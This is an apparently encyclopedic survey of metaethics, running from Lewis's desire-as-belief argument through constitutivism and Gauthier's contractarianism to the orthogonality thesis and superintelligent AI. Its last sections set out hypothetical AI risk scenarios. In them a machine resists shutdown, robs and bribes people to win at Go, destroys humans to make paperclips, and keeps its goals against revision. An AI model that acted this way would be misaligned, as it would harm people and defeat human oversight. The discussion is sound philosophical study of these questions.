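Beliefs might limit a person's ends even where coherence among preferences does not. If believing that something is good rationally required wanting it, people could change their ends by reasoning about what is good. David Lewis argued against a version of this idea in *Desire as belief* (1988).

In Lewis's example, a department has to choose between two candidates for a job. Neiss is an affable and fair-minded old friend. Meane is the opposite but a little better at philosophy. If the members appoint Meane because they believe it would be good, an anti-Humean may say that this belief moved them without help from any separate desire. Lewis considers the view that a rational agent wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good:

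V(A) = P(A is good)

V(A) is how much an agent wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is her degree of belief. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) sets out a simple form of Lewis's argument, which adds the premise that learning that A is true should not change how much she wants A. In the decision theory Lewis uses, the value of A is an average over the ways A might come true, weighted by how likely each is given A, and learning that A is true does not change those weights.

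If the equation holds both before and after she learns A, it follows that

P(A is good, given A) = P(A is good)

So a department member's belief about whether Meane's appointment would be good must be independent of whether Meane gets the job. Suppose it is, and she thinks all four possibilities in the table equally likely. Then a reliable colleague tells her only that "Meane will get the job" and "Meane's appointment would be good" are not both true. She rules out the possibility that both are true and divides her belief equally among the other three.

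| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and this is good. | 1/4 | 0 |
| Meane gets the job, and this is not good. | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would have been good. | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get the job, and it would not have been good. | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Before the colleague spoke, she believed to degree 1/2 that the appointment would be good, and learning that Meane had the job would not have changed this. Now she believes it to degree 1/3, so by the equation she should want the appointment to degree 1/3. But if she learned that Meane had the job, she would be certain that the appointment was not good, so by the equation she should want it to degree 0. Since learning about the appointment is not supposed to change how much she wants it, 1/3 would have to equal 0.

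### Replies to Lewis

Broome (1991) says in *Desire, belief and expectation* that neither side needs Lewis's equation. He thinks a rational person should want something in proportion to its *expected* goodness, which depends on both how good it might be and how likely it is to be good. Suppose someone is certain that a gift would have a value of 1, and thinks a vaccine has a 50% chance of having a value of 100 and otherwise would have none. Lewis's equation implies that she should want to give the gift more than the vaccine, but Broome's view favours the vaccine because its expected value is 50 and the gift's is 1.

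Broome's view is consistent with decision theory. In the case of Meane, the expected goodness of the appointment on the supposition that it happens is 0 after the colleague's remark, and it stays at 0 if Meane gets the job. This seems right, since she already knows that if the appointment happens, it will not be good. An anti-Humean can therefore keep the idea that rational desires match beliefs about the good and give up only Lewis's way of measuring the match.

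Bradley and List defend a restricted form of the equation. They separate facts about what happens from facts about what is good. If an agent treats the two as independent and learns only about what happens, the contradiction never arises. The colleague's remark causes trouble because it mixes the two. They argue that once an agent thinks the two are connected, we should no longer expect her desire to stay the same when she learns what has happened, so Lewis can't rely on his other premise. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further, arguing that this premise is inconsistent with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis assumed. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, also argues that Lewis relies on an assumption that is false by his own principles.

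Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept Lewis's result but point out that it assumes "A is good" picks out the same proposition however the agent's beliefs change. If what is good depends partly on her state of mind, the proposition can change along with her beliefs, and the equation can still hold. Lewis considered this too easy a victory for the anti-Humean, because the goodness involved would not be objective. This reply does not help moral realists, but some anti-realists could use it.

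Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), prove a stronger version of Lewis's result but suggest other ways to avoid its conclusion. One is to say that the result applies only to extremely idealised agents. Another is to measure desire by what A would cause, instead of by what learning A would indicate. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that versions of the argument still apply to some ways of doing this, and that the formulation that avoids them has its own problems.

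Lewis argues against an exact match between degrees of desire and degrees of belief. Motivational internalists claim much less, namely that a rational person who judges an act right will have *some* motivation to do it. They can accept that the strength of this motivation also depends on how tired the person is or what else she wants. Lewis's argument does not show that her judgement cannot motivate her, or that it does so only with the help of a desire she already had. But it does show that anti-Humeans cannot assume that a precise theory of belief and desire will accommodate their view.

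Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Humeans and anti-Humeans might all want some version of the equation to be true, as might both those who think value is objective and those who think it is subjective. The equation requires desires to follow beliefs about what is good, but it does not determine which of those beliefs are correct. If the poisoner were certain that it would be good for his patients to die, the equation would require him to want their deaths as strongly as possible.

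## Attempts to derive morality from agency or self-interest

A poisoner who wants as few patients as possible to recover can have coherent preferences. To act on them, he needs to be alive, free to move and able to think. Some philosophers argue that anyone who needs these things is committed to respecting other people, whatever else he wants. Others argue that the poisoner would do better for himself by becoming someone who keeps agreements. Neither argument is supposed to rely on a moral premise, so if either worked, he could not reject its conclusion as somebody else's values.

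The arguments from agency belong to constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because following or accepting them is part of being an agent.

### Gewirth on freedom and well-being

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, restates an argument from his 1978 book *Reason and Morality*. Each agent has to go through it in the first person:

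1. I act for purposes that I regard as good.
2. I cannot act successfully without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. So other people ought at least not to take them from me. In other words, I have a right to them. *(Critics mainly reject this step.)*
4. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
5. So every other agent has it too, and I ought to respect it.

"Good" in step 1 need not mean morally good, since the poisoner regards his patients' deaths as good. Gewirth calls the right in step 3 prudential, because the agent bases it on his own needs. It becomes a moral right only in step 5, where he has to take other people's interests into account.

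Step 4 is stronger than it looks. Suppose a man says that he has the right only because he is male. Pomona College's (2021) notes on the argument explain that he would have to admit he would lack the right if he were not male. But according to step 3, he must claim the right because he needs freedom and well-being to act, and he would need them whatever his sex.

Gewirth supports step 3 by trying to derive a contradiction from its denial. If I deny that others ought to leave my freedom alone, I have to accept that they may take it. I then have to accept that I may go without it, which contradicts my claim that I must have it.

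Martin Golding objected that an amoralist could refuse to talk about rights, and so neither assert nor deny that he has any. Gewirth replied that even an amoralist needs the word "ought". If he can save his life only by doing a certain thing, he will think that he ought to do it. He must then think that he ought to be free to do it, and therefore that others ought not to stop him.

That last step seems to be a mistake. Suppose two castaways find a flask with enough water for one of them. Each thinks "I ought to drink this", but neither has to think that the other ought to hold back. Each can accept that the other has an equally good reason to grab the flask, and still try to grab it first.

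Gewirth insists that all these claims share one standard, the agent's own needs. By that standard, "she ought not to take the water" means only that her taking it would be bad for him. The amoralist can agree with that and, when he generalises, can also agree that his taking it would be bad for her, but he still has no reason to leave it for her.

### Korsgaard on valuing one's own humanity

Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, tries to show that the ends reason requires include respect for other people:

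1. Human beings can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons to act.
2. They get their reasons from a conception of who they are, such as being a mother or a member of a religion.
3. They need some such conception because they are human, meaning that they are animals who reflect in this way.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason must value her own humanity. *(Some critics reject this step.)*
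5. Reasons are public, so she must value the humanity of others too. *(Many critics reject this step.)*

Korsgaard accepts that the conceptions in step 2 vary between societies. Someone who sees herself as an immortal soul will think the worst thing she can do is sin, while someone who identifies with her reputation will think it is to act dishonourably. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to reach something that all these people share. A woman may care about her duties as a mother, but if she asks why it matters that she live up to that role, Korsgaard thinks part of the answer is that a human being needs some role to live up to. If she thought this need did not matter, she would have no reason to do anything.

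One objection to step 4 is that people need not value everything that makes their other values possible. Nobody could enjoy a concert without air, but concert-goers do not value air for its own sake. Korsgaard has since answered that valuing a person just consists in treating what that person chooses as worth having, so anyone who treats her own choices this way already values herself. But in this sense the poisoner values himself merely by thinking his plans are worth carrying out. Baehr (2003) argues in *Korsgaard on the Foundations of Moral Obligation* that the sense in which we must value our own humanity is too weak to support moral obligation.

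Korsgaard does not think consistency is enough to get from step 4 to step 5, and she agrees with critics who make this objection to Gewirth. Consistency can require me to admit that your desires give you reasons, just as mine do for me, but I need not share your reasons, and we might remain permanently at odds. She adds that even if consistency were enough, it would show that I owe it to *myself* to treat you well, whereas she wants to show that I owe it to you.

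To fill the gap, Korsgaard borrows an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone invents a word for a sensation they could not describe to anyone else. Whatever they apply the word to will seem right to them, so they can never use it wrongly, and a word that nobody can use wrongly has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks reasons are similar, because a person must be able to be wrong about them too. If I tell you to picture a yellow spot, you can hardly help doing it. If I call your name and you keep walking, you are now ignoring me. She concludes that other people's reasons can affect us directly, without our first deciding to take an interest in them.

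These examples show that people can make each other think, and perhaps that nobody could have reasons that others were unable to understand. But people can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player sees why her opponent wants to save his queen, and this helps her to capture it. Korsgaard herself says that Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that nobody else could *in principle* learn. The corresponding conclusion about reasons would be that the poisoner and other people could come to share each other's reasons, and he can accept that without changing his plans.

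### Smith on ideal agents

Michael Smith looks for moral requirements in the idea of a perfect agent. In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, he hoped that people whose desires were beyond rational criticism would all end up with the same basic ones. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that this approach leads to a dead end, and now starts from what agents are. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, argues roughly as follows:

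1. What I have reason to do depends on what an ideal version of me would want me to do.
2. An agent is something that can find out what the world is like and satisfy its desires. An ideal agent does both as well as possible, and not by luck.
3. My abilities now depend on what I did earlier. So an ideal agent must want, for its own sake, to have these abilities in future and not to interfere with its own use of them.
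4. My abilities also depend on what other agents do. So ideal agents must want the same for every agent. *(Critics can reject this step even if they accept step 3.)*
5. So everyone has reason to help others to have these abilities, and not to interfere with their use.

Smith thinks that an agent can be safe from its earlier self only if it reliably cares about its own later abilities. Suppose a gambler burns letters from the bank unopened because he would rather not know what he owes. Next month he will have false beliefs about what he can afford. Someone who merely happens not to want to deceive himself avoids this only by luck, since he would have burned the letters too if he had felt like it.

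Humeans who tie reasons to what an ideal agent would want say that such an agent could have any basic desires. If Smith is right, their view contradicts itself, because being ideal requires particular basic desires. Smith derives two moral principles from these desires. One resembles deontology and forbids interfering with others, and the other resembles consequentialism and requires helping them, so people have to weigh the two when they conflict. The ban on interference does not protect people who are themselves interfering with others, so Smith can say that others may stop the coherent Caligula, and that Caligula himself has reason to stop.

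Step 3 is open to doubt because a desire is not the only possible safeguard. The gambler's bank could ring him every morning, for example. Step 4 has a larger gap. I am safer among people who would never want to deceive or hurt me, but that safety depends on their desires, not mine. If I cared nothing for them, my abilities would be as secure as before, and only theirs would be at risk. Smith would reply that no agent is ideal unless all of them are, because each depends on the others. But being ideal is then a shared achievement, and someone whose own abilities are secure may wonder why she should care about contributing to it.

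*Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* reports that Michael Bukowski rejects Smith's premises about what ideal agents want and doubts that their wants would give anyone else a reason. It argues that Smith can answer both objections.

### The shmagent

Enoch asked in 2006 why anyone should care about being an agent, even if one of these derivations succeeded in showing that a being without respect for others was not really one. He imagined a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim constitutivists say all agents have. In Korsgaard's theory, this is the aim of making oneself into a unified person through one's actions. The shmagent is content to lack this aim and to perform "shmactions" instead of actions.

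Telling the shmagent that he is not an agent only classifies him, without showing that this is a defect. A person who moves chess pieces without trying to win is not playing chess, but there is nothing wrong with that unless he has a reason to play. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) illustrates the point with a chess game in a building that is about to collapse. The rules and aim of chess still determine the best move, but the players should get out. Enoch argues that the norms of agency similarly bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that constitutivists cannot find this reason within agency itself.

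Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess because it includes every other activity, such as playing chess, gardening and deciding to give up both. Someone can stop playing chess while she considers whether the game is worth playing, but she has to be an agent to consider whether agency is worthwhile, because only agents weigh reasons. Ferrero accepts that people can leave agency by falling asleep or killing themselves, but argues that a person who is thinking about suicide is still looking for good reasons, as agents do. A creature that was indifferent to reasons could not ask for one, so it would not be posing a challenge even if it produced the right sounds.

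Enoch suggested that a shmagent might instead take part in agency without caring about it, like someone who plays chess only because a gunman is forcing her to. Ferrero answers that this player is pretending to play chess, and that pretending is itself an action, so a person who tried to go through the motions of agency would still be performing actions.

In *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), Enoch answers that it does not matter whether anyone could occupy the shmagent's position. A philosopher who published a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the mind would be inconsistent, but other people who write papers would still have to deal with her argument. Agents likewise need to know whether the norms of agency have any authority over them, and learning that nobody can ask this from outside agency does not answer the question. Being unavoidable does not give something authority either. In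 Silverstein's example, someone falling from a great height cannot stop, but it doesn't follow that she should be falling.

Silverstein also denies that agency is inescapable in any interesting sense. He compares agency to his office, which he can leave only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but which isn't a prison for that reason. He still defends constitutivism, because he thinks that questions about reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view. If so, the norms of agency could settle every question about reasons.

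Enoch's own defense of moral realism may make it harder for him to press the objection. Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, notes that this defense rests partly on the claims that we cannot deliberate without believing in normative facts and that deliberation is "rationally non-optional". If Enoch can appeal to the non-optionality of deliberation, it is unclear why constitutivists cannot make the same appeal for agency.

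Ferrero's reply works well against an imagined outsider who demands a reason to become an agent, but it does not show that any moral norm is part of agency. Ferrero says that he is not trying to derive particular norms. The poisoner weighs reasons, makes plans and carries them out, so he is clearly an agent and not a shmagent. Even if agency is inescapable, constitutivists still need the disputed steps in Gewirth's, Korsgaard's or Smith's argument to show that the poisoner is doing anything wrong.

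### Gauthier on the advantage of being trustworthy

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes discussed a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever doing so benefits him. David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by showing that self-interested people have reason to become trustworthy, without assuming that they have any moral ends.

He starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two strangers agree to swap goods by each leaving a box for the other to collect. They will never meet again, and either can leave an empty box. Each values her own goods at 1 and the other's at 2.

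| | The other leaves the goods | The other leaves an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| **You leave the goods** | You get 2, she gets 2 | You get 0, she gets 3 |
| **You leave an empty box** | You get 3, she gets 0 | You get 1, she gets 1 |

Whatever the other trader does, you get 1 more by leaving an empty box. She is in the same position, so if you both choose what is best for yourselves, you each get 1 when you could each have had 2.

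Gauthier suggests that people can choose what kind of person to be before they trade. A *straightforward maximiser* always leaves an empty box. A *constrained maximiser* leaves the goods if she thinks the other trader is also one, and otherwise leaves an empty box. If everyone could see which kind each trader was, constrained maximisers would get a payoff of 2 from each other and 1 from straightforward maximisers, who would never get more than 1.

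Real people can see each other's characters only imperfectly. Gauthier's condition for when constraint still pays needs three quantities:

- *r* is the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser wrongly trusts a straightforward one, who takes advantage of her.

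Everyone gets 1 when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximiser gains a further 1 whenever she cooperates successfully, which has a chance of *rp*. She loses 1 whenever somebody cheats her, which has a chance of (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser gains a further 2 whenever he cheats someone, which has a chance of *rq*. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

constrained: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

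straightforward: 1 + 2*rq*

The constrained maximiser does better if *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, or equivalently if

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

Suppose that half the population are constrained maximisers, who recognise each other 80% of the time and are exploited in 20% of their encounters with straightforward maximisers. Then *p*/*q* is 4, above the required 3, and a constrained maximiser can expect 1.3 from each trade, compared with 1.2 for a straightforward one. If only a quarter of the population are constrained maximisers, *p*/*q* would have to exceed 5, and they can expect 1.05, compared with 1.1 for straightforward maximisers. With these chances of recognition, constrained maximisers do better only if they make up more than a third of the population.

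The condition is therefore no help in a society of cheats, where *r* is close to zero and nobody would gain by being the first to reform. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, makes a related criticism. He improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation, but argues that the model works only for a single person who enters a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition rationally, she cannot treat *r* as fixed, because *r* depends on what they all decide.

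It is also unclear whether a disposition worth having makes each act that results from it rational. Once the other trader has left her goods, you would do better to leave an empty box, even if she agreed to trade only because you seemed trustworthy. Gauthier holds that acting on a rational disposition is rational, much as defenders of resolute choice say people should stick to a good plan.

Parfit gives a counterexample. A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. If trustworthiness is like the drug, Gauthier has given people a reason to acquire it but has not shown that the Foole is wrong about what to do when it is time to act.

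### People who are powerless or easy to deceive

The argument applies only to dealings with people we do better by cooperating with. Suppose one of the traders is strong enough to take the other's goods by force. He gets 3 by taking them and would get only 2 from an honest swap, so he loses by cooperating, however well people recognise each other. Gauthier acknowledges that a morality based on mutual benefit does not protect animals, or people too severely disabled to offer anything in return.

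He tries to do better for people whom others have overpowered by arguing that a fair bargain cannot start from gains made by coercion, partly because the victims would have no reason to keep the bargain once the coercion stopped. This gives masters a reason to worry only if their slaves might one day be free. Slaves whose masters can keep them in chains for good are the people who most need morality's protection, but the argument gives those masters no reason to provide it.

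People who are easy to deceive are not much better off. Hobbes told the Foole that nobody can count on others failing to notice what he is like. Gauthier thinks people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their characters imperfectly but better than by guessing. That may be true of most people, but suppose a gifted liar fools trustworthy people 90% of the time in the population where half of people are constrained maximisers. He can expect 1.9 from each trade, but would get only 1.4 if he reformed, even if every trustworthy person recognised it at once.

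Someone could also be honest except on the rare occasions when cheating would bring a fortune and nobody could find out. Her friends would be unlikely to notice the exception, and she would gain almost all the benefits of a good character. Gauthier's argument gives her no clear reason to be honest on those occasions too.

People's belief that others can detect their intentions may still explain why they cooperate as much as they do. In many experiments, people cooperate even when they would earn more by defecting. Capraro and Halpern (2016) suggest that a player may think that if he switches to defection, the other player will notice, perhaps because he looks guilty, and will defect too. Suppose a trader is sure that her partner plans to leave the goods. With the payoffs above, she does better to leave hers if she thinks there is more than an even chance that her partner would detect a change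 of plan. This explanation holds even if she is wrong about how easily others can detect her intentions.

### Cooperation without a choice of character

Natural selection can favour cooperation in creatures that never choose a disposition, as in reciprocal altruism. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies for repeated prisoner's dilemmas and described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit computer programs and had each program play 200 rounds against every other one. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, won against 13 other entries. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and tit-for-tat won again. It did well because it got so many other programs to cooperate.

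Tit-for-tat performs badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two take turns punishing each other until another mistake breaks the pattern. With the traders' payoffs, each then averages 1.5 a round instead of 2.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) that cooperation can spread even among individuals who meet only once, if cooperators tend to meet other cooperators. This can happen without them recognising each other, for example if they live near their relatives or near others who have copied the same behaviour.

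We can compare these explanations using the same payoffs for the traders. The giver loses 1 by leaving the goods and the receiver gains 2, so in each explanation cooperation is advantageous if some probability or proportion is greater than 1/2.

| What sustains cooperation | What has to exceed 1/2 |
|---|---|
| Kinship (Hamilton's rule) | The relatedness of giver and receiver |
| Repeated meetings (Axelrod) | The chance of another meeting, if the partner plays tit-for-tat |
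| Like meeting like (Skyrms) | The difference between a cooperator's and a defector's chances of meeting a cooperator |
| Visible intentions (Capraro and Halpern) | The believed chance that the partner would detect a change of plan |

In each case, the benefits of cooperating are likely enough to return to cooperators or their genes. Gauthier's condition is harder to meet because his cooperators depend on recognising each other, and straightforward maximisers benefit when cooperators mistake them for fellow cooperators.

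Skyrms also asked why people so often divide things equally. Suppose two individuals each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. In a population where everyone demands half, anyone who demands two-thirds gets nothing and anyone who demands a third gets less than the others, so equal division is stable. But a population in which half demand one-third and half demand two-thirds is also stable. Those who demand a third always get it, and those who demand two-thirds get it half the time, so both groups average a third. A newcomer who demanded half would get it only when paired with someone who demands a third, and so would average a quarter.

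In Skyrms's simulations, most populations ended up dividing equally, but many ended up in the mixed state. Equal division became much more common when individuals tended to meet others of their own type, because greedy individuals then met each other more often and got nothing.

These models predict conduct, which need not involve any moral belief. Axelrod's programs reciprocated cooperation without any belief that they ought to. People who divide cakes equally may well believe that equal shares are fair. But in the models, equal division spreads because of what each strategy gains, and that explanation would be the same whether or not the belief was true.

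They can also explain a belief in unequal shares. Suppose a society has two visible castes. When members of different castes meet, the upper caste always demands two-thirds and the lower caste one-third. No individual can gain by acting differently, since anyone in the lower caste who demanded half would get nothing. Both castes might come to believe that this arrangement is just. If such a society met one that divides equally, each could explain the other's moral beliefs in the same way as its own. A realist who wanted to say that one society is right would need a further claim about what makes a division just, such as Copp's theory that moral truths are about which rules would best meet a society's needs.

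## Whether more intelligent agents would reach moral truth

If one society is right about how to divide a cake and another is wrong, it seems that clever enough people should be able to find out which is right, and perhaps they would then want to divide it the right way. Recent discussion of this idea is mostly about artificial intelligence, because an artificial agent need not share any of the feelings that evolution gave people. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that such an agent could be far more intelligent than any human and still want something we would consider pointless.

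### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use this skill to count grains of sand, calculate digits of pi forever or make as many paperclips as possible.

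The word "almost" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- *Possibility.* A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.
- *Likelihood.* The highly intelligent agents that people actually build, or that evolve, are likely to have goals unrelated to morality.
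- *Stability.* An agent would keep its final goal as it became more intelligent.

The orthogonality thesis is only the first claim. Bostrom says it does not imply that we could easily give a superintelligent agent whatever goal we chose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that a statement of the thesis by the researcher Stuart Armstrong blurs the first two claims, because it could mean either that few combinations of intelligence and motivation are impossible or that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any motivation.

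The thesis resembles Hume's view of reason and passion but does not depend on it. Bostrom points out that even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, an agent might still have desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. Its mind might even be so alien that it had nothing we would call beliefs or desires.

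### Armstrong's case for possibility

Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence* (2012), argues that denying the possibility claim commits someone to very strong claims about what nobody could build. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for any agent to use. For any other goal, the argument is roughly this:

1. An agent with unlimited computing power could pursue the goal extremely well.
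2. That agent could design the best possible agent with the same goal that could exist in our world.
3. So anyone who thinks no highly intelligent agent could have this goal must say that even this designer would fail. They must also say that a human society would fail if it spent a million years trying, and that no process of training or evolution could produce such an agent.

To support the first step, Armstrong cites AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which he says works with any utility function. A commenter objected that AIXI only maximises a reward signal it receives, which is different from having a goal about the world, such as making paperclips. Armstrong accepted the correction and said he would see which parts of the argument he could rescue.

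Another of his arguments doesn't rely on AIXI. It involves an oracle, a machine that accurately answers any question about the world, including what would happen if somebody did a certain thing. We could connect the oracle to a much less intelligent agent that wants paperclips. The agent would ask how many paperclips each of its possible actions would produce, then choose the best one. The combined system would be extremely good at making paperclips. Anyone who denies that it could exist would have to say either that such an oracle is impossible or that an agent with the wrong goal somehow couldn't get its answers.

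This system as a whole is very intelligent in Bostrom's sense, even though the part that makes the choices does not understand much. His thesis concerns only intelligence in that sense.

Armstrong also argues that intelligent agents would be unlikely to converge on the same few goals. Designers who had immoral goals and expected their agent to become moral would do everything they could to prevent that, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts.

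A commenter suggested that agents might be able to improve themselves beyond a certain point only if they are good at philosophy, and that anyone good enough at philosophy might decide that one particular goal is the right one. Armstrong replied that we do not know enough to rule this out or to call it likely. His reply seems right, so his argument better supports the claim that highly intelligent agents could have different goals than the claim that they probably would.

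### From moral truth to moral goals

The argument on the other side has a simple form. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives a version of it:

1. There are moral truths.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including true moral beliefs.
3. Believing that something is wrong is a strong motive not to do it.
4. So superintelligent agents would probably have goals that fit the moral truth.

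In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) identifies an assumption behind each of the first three steps and calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The example of an agent that wants only paperclips shows what happens if any one of these assumptions is false.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
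| *Realism:* some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes are. | There is no independent moral truth for the agent to discover. |
| *Knowability:* any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover these truths. | The agent masters physics and psychology but never learns that it is wrong to kill people for their atoms. |
| *Motivational internalism*, in a strong form: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows these truths acts on them. | The agent knows that it is wrong to kill people, and kills them. |

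Some replies to the Darwinian dilemma make it harder to defend the idea that intelligent agents could come to know moral truth. Enoch's reply relies on the claim that natural selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing survival. If an artificial agent started with no evolved values, his reply would give no reason to expect it to find the moral truth. Realists like FitzPatrick, who think that people can recognise moral reasons by reflection, have better grounds for expecting a machine to do the same.

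The third assumption is also stronger than the usual internalist claim, which is only that moral judgement brings *some* motivation. The argument requires a motive strong enough to outweigh the desire for paperclips. It also requires that any highly intelligent agent would have this motive, whereas many internalists limit their claim to rational agents, and by "rational" they mean more than being good at finding ways to achieve one's goals.

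A realist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom illustrates this with Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning how to move all his pain to Tuesdays. Similarly, an agent might be extremely intelligent in other ways but lack whatever faculty people need to understand moral truths fully. A naturalist like Copp can even say that the agent fully understands moral truths. It could work out which rules would best meet a society's needs, and use that knowledge to predict what its victims will do.

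An anti-realist can also reject the thesis. If Korsgaard is right that anyone who acts for reasons is committed to valuing humanity, a highly intelligent agent might recognise this commitment even if no moral truth is independent of agency. Moral convergence could therefore occur without Häggström's three assumptions if the disputed steps in Korsgaard's argument hold.

Even if an agent did act on the moral truth, humans might not like the result. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of an agent that discovers that pleasure is the only good. The agent would have strong reason to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

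### Do arguments about AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, consider the argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

They object that the premises use different notions of intelligence. The first requires general intelligence, which includes all human cognitive abilities. The second requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. Ethical reasoning is a human cognitive ability, so an agent with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and see that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips.

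Häggström quotes Müller and Cannon's example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. Defenders of the argument expect the machine to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing people is bad and that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They think it is arbitrary to allow the machine the first kind of thought but not the second.

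Häggström agrees that the machine could consider such thoughts, but denies that it would have to accept them. More intelligent agents are *less* likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping promises is better when the number of wins is the same.

This reply is weak as it stands, because a machine that understood English would know that people do not use "better" that way. Häggström has a stronger reply to readers who want a more objective meaning. Suppose "killing everyone is bad" means that killing everyone would reduce total pleasure minus suffering. The machine could agree with the statement and still not care, because its goal is to win at Go.

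Müller and Cannon are right that we should not assume that a superintelligent agent would be unable to think about ethics. But the argument for AI risk needs only the claim that an agent could understand ethics without adopting moral goals. Clarke-Doane's traveller, who knows what she ought to do and still has to decide what to do, makes this claim easier to believe. To reject the claim, Müller and Cannon would need something like Häggström's third assumption.

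### Working out a complicated goal

In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), the philosopher Steve Petersen gives a different reason to expect a superintelligent agent to reason morally. Nobody can write down a goal like "help people to live well" in full, so an agent with such a goal would have to work out what the goal is. It would have examples, instructions and corrections, some of them conflicting, and would look for the interpretation that made the best sense of them together. People reason about ethics in a similar way when they adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together.

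Petersen adds that a superintelligent agent would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of other agents. It might therefore consider others' goals when looking for a coherent set, and its reasoning could be ethical even if nobody had programmed it to be.

The first part of this argument is plausible for complicated goals. It also shows that an agent can reason about its final ends while remaining instrumentally rational, since it has to know what it is trying to achieve. But the aims an agent reaches by becoming more coherent depend on the aims it starts with. The poisoner may have to decide whether a patient who survives in a coma counts as recovered, and he can make his aims more coherent without coming to care about his patients.

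The second part is less secure. Bostrom also thinks the boundaries between software agents might be unclear, because they could copy themselves and exchange memories, and he suggests telling them apart by their final values instead. If an agent cared about its copies because they shared its goal, that alone would give it no reason to care about anyone who did not share it.

### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

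Suppose an agent that wants paperclips wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Häggström says it needs some standard for comparing the two goals. Because it still wants paperclips, it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and will usually conclude that it should keep its current goal. Bostrom calls this reason for keeping one's final goals "goal-content integrity".

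The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the agent could not use a more fundamental standard and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that the agent's final goal would then have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than just to make paperclips. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals that moral truth cannot alter.

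Agents sometimes have good instrumental reasons to change their goals. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful agent threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip-maker starts to care about ecosystems instead. If the paperclip-maker agrees, the other agent will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip-maker changes its goal because it calculates that more paperclips will exist if it does.

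In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) apply the same idea to trust. Suppose an agent promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, the agent gains nothing by rewarding her, so she has no reason to believe the promise. If the agent could visibly change itself to hate breaking its word, she would help, and it would do better by its original standard. This is close to Gauthier's argument for becoming trustworthy and has a similar limit, since an agent so powerful that it need not care how others treat it has no reason to change.

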